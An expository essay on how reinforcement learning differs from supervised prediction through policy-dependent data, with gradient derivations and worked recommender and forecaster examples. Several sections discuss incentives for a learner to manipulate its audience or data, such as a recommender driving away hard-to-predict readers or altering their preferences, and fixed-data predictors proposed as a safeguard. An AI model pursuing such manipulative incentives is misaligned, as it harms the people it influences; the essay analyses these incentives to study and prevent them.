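# Policy-dependent data and the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised prediction

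## What does it mean for training data to depend on the learner?

Machine learning is a way of building software without writing its rules by hand. The software contains numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure changes them little by little until the software does better by some numerical measure. In supervised learning, the most familiar kind, the procedure works through examples with known answers, such as photographs with labels or past days with a record of whether it rained. In reinforcement learning, the software acts, gets a score for what it did, and acts again.

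Reinforcement learning and supervised prediction differ partly in where their data come from. A supervised learner's answers cannot affect the examples it is trained on, whereas a reinforcement learner's past actions help determine which situations it meets later. Some AI safety researchers argue from this difference that training pushes a system toward influencing people or events when the influence can improve its later scores, and that a fixed dataset removes this push. According to a competing explanation, the push depends mainly on whether the score penalizes wrong predictions or rewards good results, wherever the data came from.

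### A forecaster that the weather ignores

Consider a program that issues a probability of rain every morning. Each past day supplies a pair (x, y), where x holds the pressure, humidity and so on, and y is 1 if rain fell and 0 if it stayed dry. The data distribution D gives how often each such pair occurs. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, describe the supervised setting in these terms: inputs come from some fixed distribution, and the aim is to predict the outputs for new inputs from that same distribution. A loss function ℓ gives each answer a number, larger for worse answers, and training looks for the parameters θ with the smallest expected loss:

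L(θ) = Σ D(x, y) · ℓ(θ; x, y)

The sum runs over every possible pair, and the parameters appear only inside ℓ. Training the program doesn't change how often it rains, so the loss can fall only if the answers get better.

The usual loss for probability forecasts is log loss. If the program gave rain a probability q, its loss is −log q on a wet day and −log(1 − q) on a dry one, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.61, a hedged forecast of 0.5 has 0.69, and an overconfident forecast of 0.9 has 0.76. For any true chance p, the expected loss −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q) is lowest at q = p, the only point where its slope in q is zero. Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief.

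The derivation held the true chance of rain, p, fixed while the forecast, q, varied, which is fine because a rain forecaster can't affect the weather. Even a perfect forecaster has an expected loss of 0.61 when the chance of rain is 0.7, but only 0.06 when the chance is 0.99. A forecaster that could affect the weather could therefore reduce its loss more by making the weather more predictable than by any improvement in its forecasts.

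### A recommender whose readers respond

Now take a program that picks the top story for each visitor to a news site. The state is the situation in which it chooses: the hour, the stories on offer, the reader and the reader's present tastes (of which the program usually has only traces, such as past clicks). Its policy is the rule, with adjustable parameters, that gives each story a probability in each state. A click earns a reward of 1. The return adds up the rewards over an episode, say one reader's visits in a month, and often shrinks the later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, as in r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the largest expected return:

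J(θ) = Σ P(τ; θ) · R(τ)

Here τ is one possible month, with all its states, stories and clicks, and R(τ) is its return. The parameters now appear in the probability of τ and not in R, because a given month of clicks has the same return whichever policy produced it. The expected return can therefore rise only if months with higher returns become more likely. The visited-state distribution describes how often each state comes up under a given policy. Data are policy-dependent if their distribution changes when the learner's parameters change.

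Readers can respond in at least two ways. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes a change in who visits from a change in what a given visitor likes. An outlet with inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. It may also change the readers who stay, because people who have seen a fake story before tend to find it more accurate afterwards, and so may be more likely to click on it. The paper calls either kind of shift auto-induced distributional shift when the algorithm's own behaviour causes it. It does not treat such a shift as bad in itself. For example, a collision alarm that works well prevents the crashes it predicts.

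A weaker kind of dependence is easy to confuse with this one. Even if readers' tastes never changed and they always came back, the recommender's data would still depend on its policy, because it would see how a reader reacts only to the story it showed. Its choice of story would affect what it learns about the readers, but not the readers themselves. The rain forecaster's data depends on its predictions in neither way, because a forecast doesn't change the weather and the forecaster learns whether Tuesday was wet whatever it predicted.

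Data are on-policy when the policy being trained produced them, and off-policy when another policy did. Jason Wei's *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* says that people who train models prefer to have a model imitate someone else's successful attempts until it has its first successes, then learn from its own. OpenAI's teaching notes, *Extra Material*, describe a standard method in which the programmer minimizes a quantity that looks like a loss. The data used to compute it must come from the most recent policy, and after a single step on a given batch, the quantity no longer tracks performance.

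A log of last year's clicks is off-policy data for this year's recommender. The log is as fixed as a weather record, and its examples come from a sampling distribution that reflects the old policy. The objective distribution, which supplies the weights in the formula for J, depends on the new policy.

### Where people have drawn the line

Mansour (1999) wrote in the lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning* that supervised learning has a fixed distribution on examples, whereas in reinforcement learning "The distribution is policy dependent!!!" (slide *Contrast with Supervised Learning*). He added that a small, local change in the policy can change the return enormously. If the recommender shows first-time visitors a different story, it changes who comes back and therefore every later state.

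Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, similarly wrote in a blog post preserved on Arbital as *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention* that supervised learning is simpler mainly because "the information provided to the algorithm does not depend on its behavior". As a result, he said, the learner doesn't need to explore, and its trainers can reuse the data. Recht's *Make It Happen* also treats dependence on the learner's behavior as a source of difficulty, because with feedback the distribution of observations changes with every action.

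The distinction matters for safety as well as for how hard learning is, though the most explicit statement of the safety point is more recent. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from LawZero, the research organisation that Yoshua Bengio founded. In this design, training depends on a fixed dataset and a prior, and not on anything that the predictor's answers later bring about. The fixed distribution, which for Mansour marked the easier kind of learning problem, serves here as a safeguard, because an attempt to manipulate future data would bring the predictor no benefit in the current training run.

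An older way to distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised learning is by the feedback the learner receives. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, define reinforcement learning, in the wording Christiano quotes, as learning how to map situations to actions "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". A reward evaluates the chosen action but, unlike a label, does not identify the correct one. Barto and Dietterich give the example of someone walking around with a mobile phone to find good reception, who can measure the signal at each spot but not see which way to go.

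In most real cases, a reward signal replaces the supervisor and the learner's actions affect the data it gets later. Bacciu's introductory university slides list both features, but either can occur without the other. Barto and Dietterich mention active learning, in which a supervised learner influences which examples it trains on, so the data depend on the learner although the labels still give the right answers. They also point out that anyone can turn a supervised task into a reinforcement learning task by treating a small loss as a large reward, though they see no reason to do so. The rain forecaster would then maximize reward, but its forecasts still wouldn't affect the rain. In general, the reverse conversion does not work, because finding the action with the highest reward is a different problem from predicting outputs.

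Crossing the kind of score with the source of the data gives four cases:

| | Data the learner cannot change | Data that respond to the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for wrong predictions | Rain forecaster trained on past weather | Recommender trained to predict the clicks of readers it has already influenced |
| Reward for the chosen action | Recommender trained on an old click log | Recommender trained on live clicks |

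The incentive to influence the world arises in the right-hand column if the source of the data creates it, and in the bottom row if the kind of score does. A remark in LawZero's overview *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) gives some support to the second explanation. The overview says that a classifier trained with log likelihood (log loss with the sign reversed) is not goal-directed, because its objective follows naturally from making observations, but that a classifier with double weight on one class does have a preference. The two classifiers could learn from the same file of examples, so the difference is in how they are scored. *The Scientist AI* also asks designers to cut off feedback about consequences, so it evidently treats both the score and the source of the data as important.

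### What an incentive is

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also wants to predict how Brazil will do. One way to be accurate is to predict a loss and then throw the game. The footballer therefore has a reason to lose on purpose, and Krueger and colleagues use different terms for having such a reason and acting on it.

In their usage, an incentive for a behaviour is *present* to the extent that the behaviour would raise performance, measured as accuracy or reward. It is *revealed* to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it performs the behaviour. The opposite terms are absent, hidden and eschewed.

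Their own example is a recommender whose performance is its accuracy in predicting clicks, the top right case in the table. If some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others, there is an incentive to drive the difficult readers away. That incentive may stay hidden from a training method that ignores how today's recommendations change tomorrow's audience. It may be revealed to an outer layer of training that compares whole runs and keeps the best, a possibility they later tested by experiment. Even then, the recommender might not pursue the incentive, because it is hard to work out which stories repel which readers, or because making better predictions improves its performance more. No such incentive exists for the rain forecaster.

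When a recommender doesn't change its audience's preferences, an outside observer has trouble telling whether the incentive to do so was hidden from it or whether the recommender was just too weak or too briefly trained to act on that incentive. Krueger and colleagues note that the behaviour can still happen incidentally when the incentive is hidden. They also distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They think the first is often preferable, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to a good argument.

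### Definition, selection and motive

People arguing about this subject tend to switch between a definition of reinforcement learning, a claim about what training selects for, and a claim about what the trained system wants.

The definition only settles how to use the term "reinforcement learning". Christiano deliberately uses it so broadly that supervised learning becomes a special case, since the data distribution and the loss can define the rewards. The rain forecaster is a reinforcement learner in this sense, but not under Mansour's contrast. The program, the weather records and every parameter update are the same either way, so we can't infer anything from the label about how the forecaster will behave.

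What training selects for depends on whether any step in the procedure favours a learner because of how its outputs changed later data or outcomes. We call such a step credit for influence, and it need not be in the code. For example, engineers might train ten recommenders on the same frozen click log, run each for a month, and keep the one with the most accurate predictions. Every update used fixed data, but the final choice favours recommenders that made their readers more predictable. Bengio and colleagues identify choosing between saved versions of a predictor by their error after deployment as one way to reintroduce pressure to steer the world.

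*Reward is not the optimization target*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that an agent whose training never strengthened thoughts about obtaining reward has no reason to seize the button that dispenses it. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will reach the optimal policy for its reward function, but only under stated conditions. If the post is right, a recommender could be rewarded for every reader it drove away without having anything like a wish for them to leave. It might only have learned to promote angry headlines, which would drive readers away regardless.

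A model might also acquire motives without getting any credit for its influence. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that a model trained to imitate human text picks up human drives, and that text can be a fixed dataset. Part of the difficulty is that "want" and "care" have no agreed meaning for software. LawZero uses a very weak definition, under which a system cares about the consequences of its outputs if those consequences in some way influence what it outputs. By that definition, the recommender with the angry headlines cares, because earlier readers' clicks shaped what it now shows.

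## Where does the learner's influence on its data appear in the gradient?

Most training procedures adjust a learner's parameters by following a gradient, which lists how quickly the expected score changes with each parameter. If a training update gives a learner credit for influencing its data, that credit must come from some part of the gradient, and we can find that part with ordinary calculus.

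### Two terms from the product rule

Let x stand for one piece of data, such as a day's weather or a reader's month of visits. Write p(x; θ) for the probability of x when the learner has parameters θ, and ℓ(x; θ) for the score on x, which may be a loss or a reward. The expected score is

J(θ) = Σ p(x; θ) · ℓ(x; θ)

where the sum runs over every possible x. The parameters can appear in both factors, so the product rule gives two sums (∇ means the gradient with respect to θ):

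∇J(θ) = Σ p(x; θ) · ∇ℓ(x; θ) + Σ ℓ(x; θ) · ∇p(x; θ)

The left-hand sum is an average over the data that the learner now gets. The other becomes one too, because ∇p = p · ∇log p. With E for that average,

∇J(θ) = E[∇ℓ(x; θ)] + E[ℓ(x; θ) · ∇log p(x; θ)]

The loss term, E[∇ℓ], improves the score on the current data, while the distribution term, E[ℓ ∇log p], improves it by changing which data occur. For each x, moving the parameters in the direction ∇log p makes x more likely, and the score ℓ determines how much weight that direction gets.

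For the rain forecaster, p is the fixed distribution D, so the distribution term is zero. The loss term gives the usual training step, which averages the gradient of the loss over a random batch of examples and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction (Lehmann, 2024, *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

For the recommender, x is a month τ, and its return R(τ) doesn't contain θ. The loss term is therefore zero and the whole gradient is a distribution term. It might seem that nobody could compute it without a model of how readers respond. But the probability of a month is a product. It multiplies the chance of the first state by, for each visit, the policy's chance of picking the story and the reader's chance of moving on to the next state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's own choices contain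 θ. If π(a|s) is the probability of story a in state s, then

∇J(θ) = E[R(τ) · Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)]

where the inner sum runs over the visits in the month. The program can estimate this from the months it has recorded, by making every choice in a month more likely in proportion to that month's return. The readers' reactions still matter, since they affect which months occur and what each one returns. (A forecast that changes the outcome it is scored on has both terms at once.)

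Programmers usually implement this gradient by minimizing −R(τ) · Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) on a stored batch, a loss-like quantity of the kind OpenAI's teaching notes describe. The software treats the batch as fixed and computes only the loss term of this stand-in, but that term equals the distribution term of the real objective, up to sign. So one can't tell from the word "loss" in a program whether its updates reward changes in the data.

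### One choice and no later state

A nonzero distribution term doesn't by itself mean that the learner can influence anything beyond its own choices. Suppose that each reader visits the news site once, and that tomorrow's readers turn up whatever today's were shown. A problem with one choice per episode is called a bandit, after the slot machine. If D(s) is the fixed distribution of readers and r(s, a) is the expected reward for showing story a to reader s, then

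J(θ) = Σ D(s) Σ π(a|s) · r(s, a)

If a piece of data is a reader together with the story shown, the policy affects which pairs occur, and the gradient is all distribution term. If a piece of data is only the reader, the readers come from a fixed distribution, the inner sum is a score that contains θ, and the same gradient, with the same value, is all loss term. The split therefore depends on what one counts as data, so the claim that reinforcement learning has only a distribution term is weaker than it sounds. Whether the policy influences later data depends on whether it changes the distribution of *states*, which it doesn't do in a bandit.

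A bandit learner gets credit for any effect the story has on the reader before the system records the reward. If the engineers defined the reward as the number of clicks over the following month, a single step would cover a month of influence.

### A two-action example

Now let readers come back. On a reader's first visit the recommender has two options. Action 1 is a summary that answers the reader's question on the spot. It earns no click, but the reader returns the next day and clicks once for certain. Action 0 is a teaser, which earns a click with probability 0.4, after which the reader never returns. In other words, action 1 pays 0 and leads to a state worth 1, while action 0 pays 0.4 and leads to a state worth 0. There is no discounting. If p is the probability of action 1, the expected return is

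J = 0.4 · (1 − p) + 1 · p = 0.4 + 0.6p

The slope in p is 0.6, so training should raise p until the recommender always shows the summary and earns 1 per reader.

The slope has two parts. The average reward on the first visit is 0.4(1 − p), which contributes −0.4. The chance of a return visit is p, and a return visit is worth 1, so the change in the state distribution contributes +1. If the update leaves out the state-distribution part, the slope is −0.4 instead of 0.6. Training then lowers p to zero, and the recommender always shows the teaser, which yields an average reward of 0.4 per reader, the lowest of any available policy.

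The data in this example depend on the policy under either update. Even the truncated update could use fresh readers at every step, all responding to the current recommender. The recommender would still change who comes back, but it would get no credit for doing so. Policy-dependent data are therefore not enough to give a learner credit for its influence, because the update must also count the effect of that influence.

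The arithmetic would be the same if action 1 brought readers back by making them anxious. The gradient contains the +1 because returning readers raise the score, whatever their reason for returning.

### The policy gradient theorem

With many states and many visits, it is impractical to work out J and differentiate it directly. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a general formula. Their proof needs two quantities. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s onward under the current policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. They are related by

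V(s) = Σ π(a|s) · Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) · V(s′)

where P(s′|s, a) is the probability that s′ comes next. Applying the product rule to V gives

∇V(s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) · Q(s, a) + Σ π(a|s) · ∇Q(s, a)

The rewards r and the transition probabilities P belong to the environment and don't contain θ. The gradient of Q is therefore just γ Σ P(s′|s, a) · ∇V(s′). Substituting this in, and writing P(s′|s) for the chance of reaching s′ from s in one step under the policy,

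∇V(s) = Σ ∇π(a|s) · Q(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s) · ∇V(s′)

So the gradient of a state's value is a local piece, which concerns the choice made in that state, plus the discounted gradient of the next state's value. That next gradient splits in the same way, and so does the one after it. Each round leaves behind a local piece with one more factor of γ. Starting from the first state s₀ and collecting the local pieces by state,

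∇J(θ) = Σ μ(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) · Q(s, a)

μ(s) = Σ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s)

Here μ(s) is the sum of the probabilities of being in state s at each time t, with later times counting for less. This is the visited-state distribution, except that it doesn't sum to 1. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) multiplies it by 1 − γ so that it does. Sutton and colleagues also proved a version for learners that maximize long-run average reward per step, and Lehmann works through the undiscounted case for continuous states and actions.

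### Where the derivative of the state distribution went

The formula contains μ but not ∇μ. Sutton and colleagues call this its key aspect: "the effect of policy changes on the distribution of states does not appear." They valued this because it makes the gradient easier to estimate in practice. Without discounting, a program that follows its policy visits states in the right proportions, and it never has to estimate how those proportions would shift if the policy changed.

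It is easy to read that sentence as meaning that policy gradients ignore the learner's effect on the states it visits. They don't. To see why, write the return in terms of immediate rewards, J = Σ μ(s) Σ π(a|s) · r(s, a), and apply the product rule to that:

∇J(θ) = Σ μ(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) · r(s, a) + Σ ∇μ(s) Σ π(a|s) · r(s, a)

Now ∇μ is there in plain sight, and the action value Q has given way to the immediate reward r. Both expressions equal ∇J. Subtracting one from the other shows that

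Σ ∇μ(s) Σ π(a|s) · r(s, a) = Σ μ(s) Σ ∇π(a|s) · [Q(s, a) − r(s, a)]

The difference Q − r is the discounted value of everything that follows the action. Q accounts for the derivative of the state distribution because an action that leads to better states has a higher Q. In the two-action example, Q is 1 for the summary and 0.4 for the teaser, and the difference is the full slope of 0.6. The immediate rewards, 0 and 0.4, contribute −0.4 to this slope, and the values of what follows, 1 and 0, contribute +1.

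A policy gradient method gives credit for influence on later states through Q. Engineers can check whether their updates give this credit by looking at which later rewards go into their estimate of Q. Replacing Q with r and changing nothing else would produce exactly the truncated update that picks the teaser. Adding a term for ∇μ while keeping Q would count the same influence twice.

### Discount zero

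Setting γ to zero removes later rewards from Q, so that Q = r. With a general discount factor, the return in the example is 0.4 + (γ − 0.4)p, so the summary is the better choice only if γ is above 0.4. At γ = 0 the slope in p is −0.4, the same as in the truncated update. The teaser is then the better choice, but under a different objective, which gives no weight to the second visit. The sum μ also includes only the first state at γ = 0, so strictly speaking the learner gets no training in any later state.

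People often call a learner with a discount of zero myopic, but scoring each step on its immediate reward isn't enough to make it so. Thomas, Jordan and colleagues (2019), in *Classical Policy Gradient*, studied an objective that averages V(s) over all the states the policy visits, weighting each state by d(s), the share of the episode's time steps spent there. Its gradient is

Σ d(s) · ∇V(s) + Σ V(s) · ∇d(s)

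They point out that at γ = 0 this objective is equivalent to the undiscounted return. V(s) is then the immediate reward in s, and averaging immediate rewards over every visited state gives the total reward divided by the episode's length.

With two time steps per reader, the averaged objective in the example is 0.2 + 0.3p, which has a slope of +0.3, so the recommender learns to show the summary. If the update treats the state distribution d as a constant, the slope is −0.2 and the recommender learns to show the teaser. Both versions score each step only on its own reward. A designer who wants a myopic learner therefore has to check both the discount in the score and how the update treats the state distribution.

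### The discount factor that implementations drop

In the exact formula, a state met at time t has weight γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.37 at step 100 and below 0.01 at step 500, so the learner would hardly train on the later parts of a long episode. Most programs drop this weight but keep the discount inside Q. They store recent experience in a buffer and draw from it uniformly, as *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes. Thomas and colleagues say that programmers omit the weight because including it makes the algorithms perform badly.

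The resulting update closely resembles Σ d(s) · ∇V(s) without the accompanying term Σ V(s) · ∇d(s). It captures how a change in the policy alters the value of each state, but it doesn't properly account for how that change alters which states occur.

Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that this update need not be the gradient of any function. In their example, an agent makes two choices in a row and gets a reward of 1 only if it picks the first option both times. Let p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities of picking the first option at the first and second choice. The discounted return is γp₁p₂, with slopes γp₂ in p₁ and γp₁ in p₂. Dropping the outer discount changes the slope in p₂ to p₁, because the second choice comes one step later. If both slopes belonged to one smooth function, differentiating the first by p₂ and the second by p₁ would give the same result.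 The results are γ and 1, which are equal only when γ = 1.

An update that is not a gradient can still lead to a sensible policy, so Nota and Thomas also built an example in which it doesn't. They set γ to zero and gave the agent a single parameter, so that it chooses action 1 with the same probability p in every state. In the first state, action 1 gives a reward of +1 and action 2 gives −1. In the second, action 1 gives −2 but leads to a reward of +100, while action 2 gives +2 but leads to −100. Always choosing action 1 is best with or without discounting, because it gives the higher first reward and a total of 99, against −99 for always choosing action 2.

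But each state's update counts only the immediate reward. The first state pushes p up with strength 2p(1 − p), and the second pushes it down with strength 4p(1 − p). The net push is downward at every value of p, so the policy approaches the one that is worst by both the discounted and the undiscounted measure. Following the exact gradient at γ = 0, which uses only the first state, would have led to action 1.

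Nota and Thomas then checked the eight policy gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library. All eight omitted the outer discount, although their full updates differ in other ways. Only one of the eight papers introducing these algorithms mentioned the omission, and two made false statements about what their formula was the gradient of. This reflects poorly on papers with hundreds or thousands of citations, and it suggests that researchers have often been unsure which objective their updates improve.

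It is less clear how much the omission matters in practice. Wang and colleagues proved that the uncorrected update still reaches the optimal return if the policy has separate parameters for every state and an episode can start in any state. This doesn't contradict the example with the +100 reward. Agarwal and colleagues cite a classic theorem that a single policy is best from every state. So when each state has its own parameters, giving a state the wrong weight changes how fast the policy improves there but not which action is best. The weights affect the final policy when states share parameters, as they do in any neural network.

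For such policies, Wang and colleagues proved only that the error in the normalized gradient shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ. In their experiments on small control tasks, the corrected and uncorrected versions generally became more alike as γ approached 1, and the uncorrected version sometimes learned faster. There is no factor to drop when γ = 1, which is the setting used in a recent line of work on language models, according to *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025).

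Without the outer discount γᵗ, the learner still gets credit for its influence unless γ = 0. With γ = 0.99, Q still includes the rewards of the next few hundred steps. In the two-action example, the only choice comes at time zero, where γᵗ is 1, so dropping the factor changes nothing and the recommender still gets credit for bringing readers back.

### How small local changes add up

A gradient describes only very small changes in the policy. For changes of any size there is the performance difference lemma, which Agarwal and colleagues credit to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. It uses the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. For an old policy π and a new policy π′,

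J(π′) − J(π) = Σ μ′(s) Σ π′(a|s) · A(s, a)

The advantages come from the old policy and the state weights μ′ from the new one. The course note *Performance Difference Lemma* proves the lemma by repeated substitution. Suppose the agent takes one action from the new policy and then returns to the old one. Its gain is the average advantage of that action. The remaining difference in value between the policies has the same form, one step later and discounted by γ. Repeating the argument at every step leaves a sum of advantages over the states the new policy visits.

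In the example above with two choices in a row and no discounting, raising both p₁ and p₂ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the return p₁p₂ from 0.25 to 0.36, a gain of 0.11. In the first state, the extra 0.1 of probability leads to a second state worth 0.5 under the old policy, which contributes 0.05. In the second state, the better choice becomes 0.1 more likely, and the new policy reaches that state with probability 0.6, which contributes 0.06. The two local gains add up to exactly 0.11.

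If we use the old policy's visits instead of the new one's, the second gain is 0.05 and the total is 0.10, which matches the gradient's prediction. The missing 0.01 is the product of the two changes, 0.1 × 0.1, and it shrinks much faster than they do. The lemma therefore gives another explanation of why ∇μ is absent from the policy gradient theorem. In each state, the advantages average to zero under the old policy, so after a very small policy change their average under the new policy is still close to zero. The shift in the state weights is multiplied by this average, and the product has no effect on the slope.

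For larger changes the shift does matter, and Kakade and Langford worked out how much. They considered a new policy that follows the old one with probability 1 − α and a candidate policy with probability α. Let 𝔸 be the candidate's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and let ε be the largest size of its expected advantage in any single state. With values multiplied by 1 − γ, as in their paper, the gain is at least

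α/(1 − γ) · [𝔸 − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1 − α))]

The 𝔸 part is the gain the gradient predicts. The part after the minus sign is a penalty for moving to states where the candidate may do worse. For small α the penalty grows with α², so a small enough step is safe whenever 𝔸 is positive. The penalty vanishes at γ = 0, where later states don't count.

The factor 1/(1 − γ) helps explain how a slight local change can make a large difference to the return, as Mansour warned. With γ = 0.99 and unscaled values, the factor is 100, so an average advantage of only 0.01 in the states that the new policy visits adds up to a gain of 1. For a recommender, tiny effects on a reader at each visit, if they raise later reward, can therefore add up to as much as the effect of one dramatic story.

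The gradient gives little weight to states that the policy rarely reaches, so it can also fail to reflect an effect that would greatly increase reward. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of states with a goal at one end, where two of the three actions lead away from the goal. With 50 states, an agent that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, and until then any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. In another of their examples, improvement in one state reduces a second state's share of visits from 0.2 to about 10⁻⁷, and progress stalls.

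The recommender could have the same problem. If it shows the summary to one reader in a thousand, a batch of 100 readers will usually include nobody who saw it, so the batch will contain no evidence that such readers return. The incentive to bring readers back remains, but a recommender trained only briefly may never learn to act on it.

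## Is amortized inference trained on fixed data?

The recommender's data depend on its policy because it affects readers, or at least what the program learns about them. Some networks generate their own training data, so the data depend on their parameters even though nobody responds to them. Amortized inference is a family of statistical methods in which some networks train this way, on their own samples, and others train on a fixed distribution.

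Suppose half the patients at a clinic have flu and half have a cold, and 40% of the flu patients but 10% of the cold patients have a high fever. The probability that a patient has both flu and a fever is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, and the probability of both a cold and a fever is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A patient with a fever therefore has flu with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8. The initial probabilities, 0.5 each, are the prior, and the updated probabilities, 0.8 for flu and 0.2 for a cold, are the posterior. In symbols, h is the hidden value (flu or cold), x is the observation (the fever), p(x, h) is the joint probability (0.2 for flu and 0.05 for a cold), and p(h|x) is the posterior.

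When h can take a vast number of values, there are too many joint probabilities to add up, and classical methods run a long computation for every new observation. This is a problem for a satellite such as NASA's Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2, which takes about a million measurements a day (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024, *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*). Amortized inference trains a network once to turn any observation directly into approximate posterior probabilities, q(h|x), so the computation used for training is spread over all later uses.

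### Samples from a simulator

One way to train such a network needs only a simulator, a program that draws h from the prior and then x given h. This method, neural posterior estimation, goes back to *Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation* (Papamakarios and Murray, 2016). It trains the network on simulated pairs with log loss, −log q(h|x). Of every 1,000 simulated patients, about 250 have a fever, and 200 of those have flu. For these patients the network has the same task as the rain forecaster, and its expected loss is lowest when it gives flu a probability of 0.8. The simulator doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so the distribution term of the gradient is zero.

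The same training has another description, in terms of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(h|x) · log [p(h|x) / q(h|x)]

The divergence is zero only if the distributions agree. This version is called the forward divergence because it averages over the true posterior. *Neural Posterior Estimation for Stochastic Epidemic Models Using Final Outcome Data* (2026) proves that the divergence, averaged over simulated observations, equals the expected log loss minus the average entropy of the true posterior. For a feverish patient, that entropy is −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2 = 0.50. The entropy doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so lowering the expected log loss lowers the average divergence by the same amount, and the program never has to compute the posterior. According to *Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (2021),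 the method recovers the posterior exactly with unlimited simulations and a flexible enough network.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, used whole datasets as the observations. Their prior-data fitted networks train on artificial datasets drawn from a fixed prior over prediction problems, and learn to predict a hidden label from the rest of the dataset. For Gaussian processes, a type of model whose exact Bayesian prediction is easy to calculate, the network's predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) proves that the exact Bayesian prediction minimizes this kind of loss whatever the network's architecture, even if an adversary chooses the inputs. The best prediction in each case therefore depends on how the labels arise given the inputs, not on which inputs come up,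 although easier inputs would lower the average loss. The theorem doesn't establish whether a particular network can represent the exact Bayesian prediction.

The simulator can also be a network that is still learning. The wake-sleep algorithm (Hinton et al., 1995) trains a generative model, which turns hidden values into artificial observations, and an inference network, which maps observations back to hidden values. In the sleep phase, the generative model produces artificial observations, and the inference network learns by log loss to recover the hidden values behind them. In the wake phase, the inference network produces hidden values for real observations, and the generative model learns from the resulting pairs.

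*Revisiting Reweighted Wake-Sleep for Models with Stochastic Control Flow* (2018) notes that the sleep update averages over data from the *current* generative model. This distribution is fixed during one update but changes over a run, because the inference network's proposals help shape the generative model that later produces the network's training data. The data are therefore policy-dependent over the run, but no sleep update credits the inference network for its proposals' effect on later data.

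Something similar happens in neural posterior estimation when the program concentrates its simulations on hidden values that have looked plausible so far, as Papamakarios and Murray do to save computing time. If 80% of the simulated patients now have flu, the joint probabilities of fever with and without flu become 0.32 and 0.02, and the network learns to output 0.94 instead of 0.8 for a feverish patient. They proved that the network learns the posterior for whatever prior the simulations used, so the user has to correct for the change of prior.

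### Samples from the network

Variational inference usually minimizes the divergence in the other direction:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(h|x) · log [q(h|x) / p(h|x)]

This reverse divergence is an average over hidden values drawn from the network, so the program estimates it by sampling from the network. It can use the joint probability in place of the posterior because log p(x, h) and log p(h|x) differ by log p(x), which is the same for every h. Minimizing the reverse divergence is therefore the same as maximizing the average of log p(x, h) − log q(h|x).

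Mnih and Gregor (2014), in *Neural Variational Inference and Learning in Belief Networks*, give the gradient as

E[(log p(x, h) − log q(h|x)) · ∇log q(h|x)]

with h drawn from the network. This is a pure distribution term. The loss term is the average of −∇log q(h|x), which is zero because the network's probabilities always add up to 1. The formula has the form of the recommender's policy gradient, with h as the action and the expression in round brackets as the reward, and Mnih and Gregor describe it as an instance of REINFORCE, an early policy gradient algorithm.

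It is also noisy, a familiar drawback of policy gradients. Earlier researchers had dismissed this way of training inference networks as infeasible, and in Mnih and Gregor's experiments it barely progressed without noise-reduction methods. One of these, subtracting a baseline from the reward, is standard in reinforcement learning. With these methods, it produced better models of handwritten digit images than wake-sleep did.

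In the clinic example, let q be the probability the network assigns to flu for a feverish patient. A draw of "flu" scores log 0.2 − log q, and a draw of "cold" scores log 0.05 − log(1 − q).

| Network's probability of flu | Score for "flu" | Score for "cold" | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.92 | −2.30 | raises q |
| 0.8 | −1.39 | −1.39 | none |
| 0.9 | −1.50 | −0.69 | lowers q |

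Training settles at 0.8, just as it did with samples from the simulator.

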